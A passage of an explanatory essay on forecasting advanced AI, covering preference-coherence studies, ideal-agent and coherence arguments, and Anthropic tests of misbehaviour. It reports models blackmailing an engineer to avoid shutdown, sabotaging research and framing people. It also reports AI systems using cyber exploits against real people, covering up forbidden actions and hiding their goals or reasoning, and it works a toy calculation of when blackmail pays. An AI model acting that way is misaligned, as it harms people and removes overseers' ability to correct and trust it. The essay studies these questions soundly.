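*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a small sample, where more accurate agents were also more consistent. But its agents had nearly mastered the benchmark, and this measure of consistency is necessarily high when accuracy is high. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time overall must have an average consistency of at least 0.81.

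A recent model's failures on long tasks can also be very systematic. *Memphis* (2026) describes an agent task with simulated workers and equipment such as lights and stands, run in several versions over three rounds. In every round, the model Sol stopped looking for lights in one version and improvised unsuitable stands in another, so an observer of the first round could have predicted much of what went wrong in the next two. In an earlier simulator with different code, improvised stands caused 14 of the 16 failures. This evidence comes from only one task.

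### Preferences that become more coherent with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

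The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favors it. In their formula, outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 percent of the time. The better this formula reproduces a model's choices, the closer those choices come to following a single ranking.

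The fit improved with scale. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25 percent for random choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

A model's preferences can be coherent without being ideal. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, which no developer would have intended. Models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, and it may also explain the mistakes that different models share.

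### How robust are these preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose one of two outcomes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings do not replicate when a model can also answer that it is indifferent. In the paper's own tests on opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the effect of order by averaging over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent, but the average hides how unstable a single answer can be.

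*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, asking models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. However, the models were estimating other people's preferences, and a model could rank outcomes consistently without assigning consistent dollar amounts to them.

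The rankings themselves seem reproducible. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models with outcomes from four areas, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect how well a model works. They asked models to write competition entries, including essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the work written after a direct appeal for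 effort 77 percent of the time. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

### Whether the two results conflict

Mazeika's and Hägele's measurements are compatible. A preference between two outcomes has no correct answer, so error-incoherence is undefined for it. A model could rank 500 outcomes without cycles and still give inconsistent answers to a difficult science question. The tasks also differ in length. Mazeika and colleagues collected one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding concerns long reasoning. Larger models became more consistent in both studies on easy questions, where models reason only briefly.

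The conflict is over what the results imply. Mazeika and colleagues think models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, which would make a capable model's failures systematic and perhaps predictable from its preferences. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to follow no stable goal. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes closest to testing whether preferences guide action, and it found no link. But the models wrote short texts and could bring about the outcomes they preferred only by writing well. An agent with many possible actions would have more opportunities both to act on a preference and to lose track of it.

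## Predicting advanced AI from an ideal agent: arguments and objections

Researchers can't measure how a future model will fail, so forecasters sometimes predict its behavior by starting from an ideal agent. They suppose that the model has some goal, work out what an agent extremely good at reaching that goal would do, and expect the model to do about as well. The method relies on efficiency, the assumption that an observer cannot predict the agent's mistakes.

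### Plans that an observer can already improve

Arbital illustrates the method with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone forecasts that it will build one factory and then stop. The argument against this forecast has four steps:

1. An observer notices that a second factory would produce more paperclips.
2. The AI can think of any useful plan that the observer can, and is at least as good at comparing plans.
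3. It would therefore also notice that a second factory beats stopping.
4. So it will not stop at one factory, unless the second factory has a flaw that the observer missed or stopping has a hidden advantage.

This rules out one plan but doesn't show which plan the AI will choose. The AI may not build the second factory either, because it may know of something better than both.

An observer who can think of better plans can rule out more forecasts. But this requires a stronger assumption, that the AI can think of plans at least that good.

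The argument is most useful against forecasts that depend on the AI making an obvious blunder. A comment on Arbital's entry gives an example from films, in which the AI loses because it cannot understand why a human would sacrifice himself. The audience understands this easily, so an AI that predicted people at least as well as the audience does would allow for it. Anyone who expects humans to win this way has to explain why the AI would fail to understand something so obvious to people.

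Arbital's main real-world analogy is the stock market. Someone who claims they can predict 10 percent changes in the S&P 500 over a month is almost certainly wrong, because other traders would have acted on the same information. But market prices are only estimates, while companies choose between plans, and Arbital denies that companies do this efficiently. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors already knew he was a bad choice. He stayed in the job because they could not make money by correcting the mistake.

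The example shows that a known error will remain unless someone has both the power and a reason to fix it. Stockfish's developers have long known that the engine misjudges fortresses, but a fix has to win enough games to justify the extra code. Similarly, an AI that can describe one of its weaknesses may be unable to change the training that produced it.

### Outcomes and instrumental goals

An ideal agent is a better guide to the outcomes an advanced AI will bring about than to its individual actions. Similarly, a chess player can predict that Stockfish will beat him, but not which moves it will make. If he predicted each of its moves by choosing the best one he could find, he would in effect be predicting a game against himself, and should expect Stockfish to win only about half the time. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the If Anyone Builds It website that he can be more confident than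 that because he knows Stockfish is better than he is at working out where moves lead.

Forecasters also use the method to predict instrumental goals, which are aims that are useful for almost any final goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, explains the reasoning. An agent that wants the world to go a certain way has a reason to control anything that would help, which could include nearly all resources. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants to cure cancer would both benefit from money, computing power and not being switched off. An observer who doesn't know which goal an AI has can therefore still predict that it would seek these things. If people would try to stop the AI, hiding its plans becomes useful too.

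AI Impacts notes two exceptions: agents whose goals are easy to satisfy completely and agents that care only about the near future. The first exception covers only agents that are content with "good enough". An AI that maximizes its probability of getting a single cup of coffee could always use extra resources, such as a power station, to raise that probability further, for example from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

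Some predictions about advanced AI don't need the efficiency assumption. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the laws of physics. Even a superintelligence would have to get energy from a source such as sunlight or nuclear fuel and move it to where it was needed. No heat engine it built could exceed the theoretical limit on efficiency. The essay concludes that a superintelligence's power industry might look fairly familiar. Such forecasts are safer because they hold for a clumsy agent as well as an ideal one, but they don't cover what the agent would use the energy for.

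### Agents that are better than humans only in some ways

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objected that efficiency is a much stronger property than most arguments about AI require. The reader argued that people usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that neither the danger nor the economic value changes suddenly when a system becomes smarter in every way. The reader added that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

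A commenter in the same thread conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but defended it as very plausible given enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and superhuman game playing. The commenter even suggested that a program must be efficient at chess to be superhuman at it. KataGo's weakness to loops contradicts that suggestion, as does the Arbital entry's own verdict on chess programs.

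Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. If a human could predict an error, the AI could too, and would already have corrected it. The logic is valid, but the second assumption contains most of the conclusion. An agent can be better than humans at spotting its errors on average and still miss one that a human sees, so the proof only works if the AI is at least as good as humans in every case.

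A forecaster often doesn't need to assume that an AI is ideal in every respect. Rejecting the film plot about self-sacrifice only requires assuming that the AI would not make that one mistake. This is reasonable if the AI has had plenty of experience with similar situations and would have done worse by getting them wrong. It is much less reasonable for situations as rare in the AI's training as large loops were in KataGo's.

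The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI can be dangerous without being ideal. Stockfish misjudges some fortresses that a beginner can recognize as draws. Yet the post puts its rating at 3700, more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would score about 99 points out of 100 against Carlsen. Similarly, the post argues, an AI that beat humans at everything except one set of visual puzzles could still be capable of taking over the world.

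This is a good reply to anyone who takes a model's silly mistakes as proof that it is harmless. How strong the reply is depends on whether an opponent can create the situations where the AI fails. A human can rarely build a fortress against Stockfish, and doing so would usually only secure a draw. KataGo's weakness was much more serious because opponents could set up the loops themselves and win.

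Before releasing a model, developers can train attackers against copies of it, much as Wang and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo. Ordinary opponents lack this advantage, but a sufficiently capable AI could also look for human blind spots.

### Do coherent agents have goals?

Even a very capable system might not pursue a goal. Some writers answer this with coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and will pay one cent to exchange a pizza for one it prefers. If it starts with onion, a trader can sell it mushroom, then pineapple, then onion again, leaving it with its original pizza and three cents less.

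The general form of the argument relies on the idea of a dominated strategy. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains that a strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. An agent can avoid such strategies by giving every outcome a consistent utility and choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. A capable AI would presumably avoid needless losses, so proponents of the argument expect it to act like a utility maximizer and steer the world toward the outcomes it values most.

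Shah objects to the last step because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other possible history, although the robot is not trying to achieve anything. The pizza buyer could also be coherent, if it values going around in circles.

Coherence therefore rules out some behavior only if we limit what the agent can care about. Mazeika and colleagues set such a limit when they tested whether language models ranked a fixed list of 500 outcomes consistently. For the same reason, an observer cannot call a plan a mistake without assuming something about the agent's goal.

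*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, one of several replies to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses a connection. If it is useful to model a system as a utility maximizer, the system's behavior will look goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction because we have to know every twitch before we can write it down. "Stockfish is trying to win", by contrast, is a very short description that correctly predicts the results of thousands of games against humans. This reply gives a practical test for whether a system has a goal, but it does not show that advanced AI will pass the test.

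Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an agent that already has some preferences, even inconsistent ones, can do better by its own standards by making them more consistent. This may gradually push it toward pursuing goals. The pressure exists only if the agent has preferences, and it could be weak compared with the effects of training.

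AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds him broadly right, but considers the issue more complex than he presented it. Its author later lost confidence in the post's definitions.

The best reason to expect advanced AI to have goals is probably how developers train it. If they reward a model for completing long tasks, a model that makes no progress gets less reward, and training changes it. Shah's argument is compatible with this, since he denies only that coherence theorems can prove that AI will have goals. But a forecast based on training depends on what developers reward and what their models learn from it, so it can't be deduced from what ideal agents do.

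### Forecasting with an unknown goal

Even if an AI has a goal, a forecaster can't work out the ideal way to reach it without knowing what the goal is. This is easy with a chess engine because everyone knows what winning means, but a language model may learn goals other than the ones its developers tried to give it.

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models shows how hard this is to control. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by acting unethically. In the best-known test, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of attempts.

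The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

They then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas but faced no temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not improved such audits. So some training carries over to very different situations, though the most obvious kind did not.

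Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

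These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on older models and measured success with a few tests and audits, while Lindsey described problems with much newer models in a wider range of situations. A method could work well on those tests and still fail in many other situations. Lindsey and Kutasov's team also agree that good behavior in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another, which makes it risky to infer a model's goal from what its developers trained it to do.

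Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell what it is trying to do either. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, observers have less evidence of its aims.

Instrumental goals offer a partial answer to the objection, since they are useful for so many final goals. A forecaster can also consider several possible goals and weight them:

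P(action) = the sum, over all possible goals g, of P(g) · P(an ideal agent with goal g takes the action).

Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent sure that a model has learned to value honesty and human control so strongly that it would never blackmail anyone. The other 30 percent covers goals for which blackmail would be the best plan. The formula then gives a 30 percent chance of blackmail. Assuming an ideal agent only settles whether the probability of blackmail is zero or one under each set of goals, so the forecaster has to get the 70 and 30 percent from knowledge of how the model was trained.

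### Where chess is a poor model

Chess has fixed rules, so an observer can list every legal move and know that a chess engine will choose one of them. Outside games, an AI may have options that nobody has thought of. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that such options will matter less than people fear. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can understand most of its moves. The essay predicts that a superintelligence will also do mostly familiar things, but faster and more efficiently.

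Commenters on the essay object that Go looks different, and that the conclusion depends on which games one considers. In tic-tac-toe, a human can match a perfect player. Chess allows more surprising play, and Go allows even more. If this trend continues, the real world should allow far more surprises than any board game, and an AI's plans could be much less familiar than AlphaZero's openings.

The usual starting position in chess favors neither side by much, but the essay points out that superhuman skill might not make up for a large disadvantage. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 points, and estimates that AlphaZero would play at only about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win easily. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from the value of a pawn to that of a queen, and a program trained to play at a disadvantage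 might set better traps. Still, predicting the winner requires knowing what each side starts with as well as how skilled it is.

Chess also has an exact score, so training an engine to win more often makes it better at what its developers want. For open-ended goals, developers have to reward a measurable substitute, and an agent that became ideal at getting this reward could move further from what they intended.

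Finally, a chess engine can play as many practice games as its developers can afford, and losing one does almost no harm. Every common mistake eventually makes it lose games, so training can correct the mistake. An AI that planned to escape human control, or to run a country's economy, could not practice millions of times in the real world. It could use simulations, but these might be wrong about exactly the details that mattered. We should therefore expect more untested weaknesses in such plans than in Stockfish's ordinary play.

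Some differences between chess engines and general AI may make chess too pessimistic a model. Unlike a chess engine, a general AI could read about its own weaknesses, ask other systems to check its plan, or write a program to handle tasks it does badly.

### One forecast worked in two ways

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 wants to know whether a new model will blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down.

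The first method treats the model as an ideal agent whose goal is to finish a project. The project has an 80 percent chance of success if the model keeps running and a 20 percent chance if another system replaces it. Blackmail prevents the shutdown with probability q, and the project fails if the blackmail fails. The project's chance of success is therefore 0.8q with blackmail and 0.2 if the model accepts the shutdown, so the model should prefer blackmail if q is above 25 percent.

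An ideal agent would also consider other plans, such as honestly persuading the engineer, and the possibility that the situation is a test. The answer changes if it cares about the engineer. Suppose it counts blackmail as being as bad as a 70-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. Even blackmail that was certain to work would then be worth only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the model should accept the shutdown.

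This analysis predicts well how incentives affect an agent that has the assumed goal. The agent should resist shutdown more when the project depends on it, and it should not make a threat that cannot work. But the analysis does not show whether the model has that goal, and it poorly predicts how often real models misbehave. An ideal agent facing the same choice should choose the same way every time, unless two plans are equally good, but one experimental model in the study by Kutasov and colleagues chose blackmail 65 percent of the time.

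The second method starts from the model's training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, in which the models did not use tools or act on their own. The models were also trained on a great deal of fiction, including stories about AIs that turn against people. Someone who knew this might predict that a model would sometimes continue such a story if an unfamiliar situation resembled its opening.

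Kutasov and colleagues consider this the main explanation for the behavior. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name did not make sabotage more useful, so an ideal agent with a fixed goal would have no reason to act differently. In the blackmail test, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

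The second method looks better partly because of hindsight. Before the experiments, the researchers had considered two other explanations, including that their training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. A forecaster in 2025 would also have had difficulty telling which explanation was right, and outsiders usually know much less about a model's training than its developers do.

It does better on the models that followed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like the test. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that they would score very well and that their scores would have limited value. Sonnet 4.5 did misbehave far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained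 on.

Knowing how a model was trained helps least in predicting its behavior when it faces a choice unlike anything its developers have tested. In such cases, developers can still get an idea of what to look for by asking what an ideal agent would do. For example, a model with a goal that its developers would reject has a reason to hide that goal from them, even if no one has seen it do so before.

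Researchers could compare the two methods by changing one feature of the test at a time. Renaming the AI leaves its incentives the same, so only the training-based forecast predicts a change in behavior. Telling the model that the engineer's secret is already public leaves the story much the same but makes the threat worthless, so an ideal agent should drop it. If each new generation of models responded less to the name and more to whether the threat was useful, the ideal agent would be a better guide to the behavior of newer models than of older ones.
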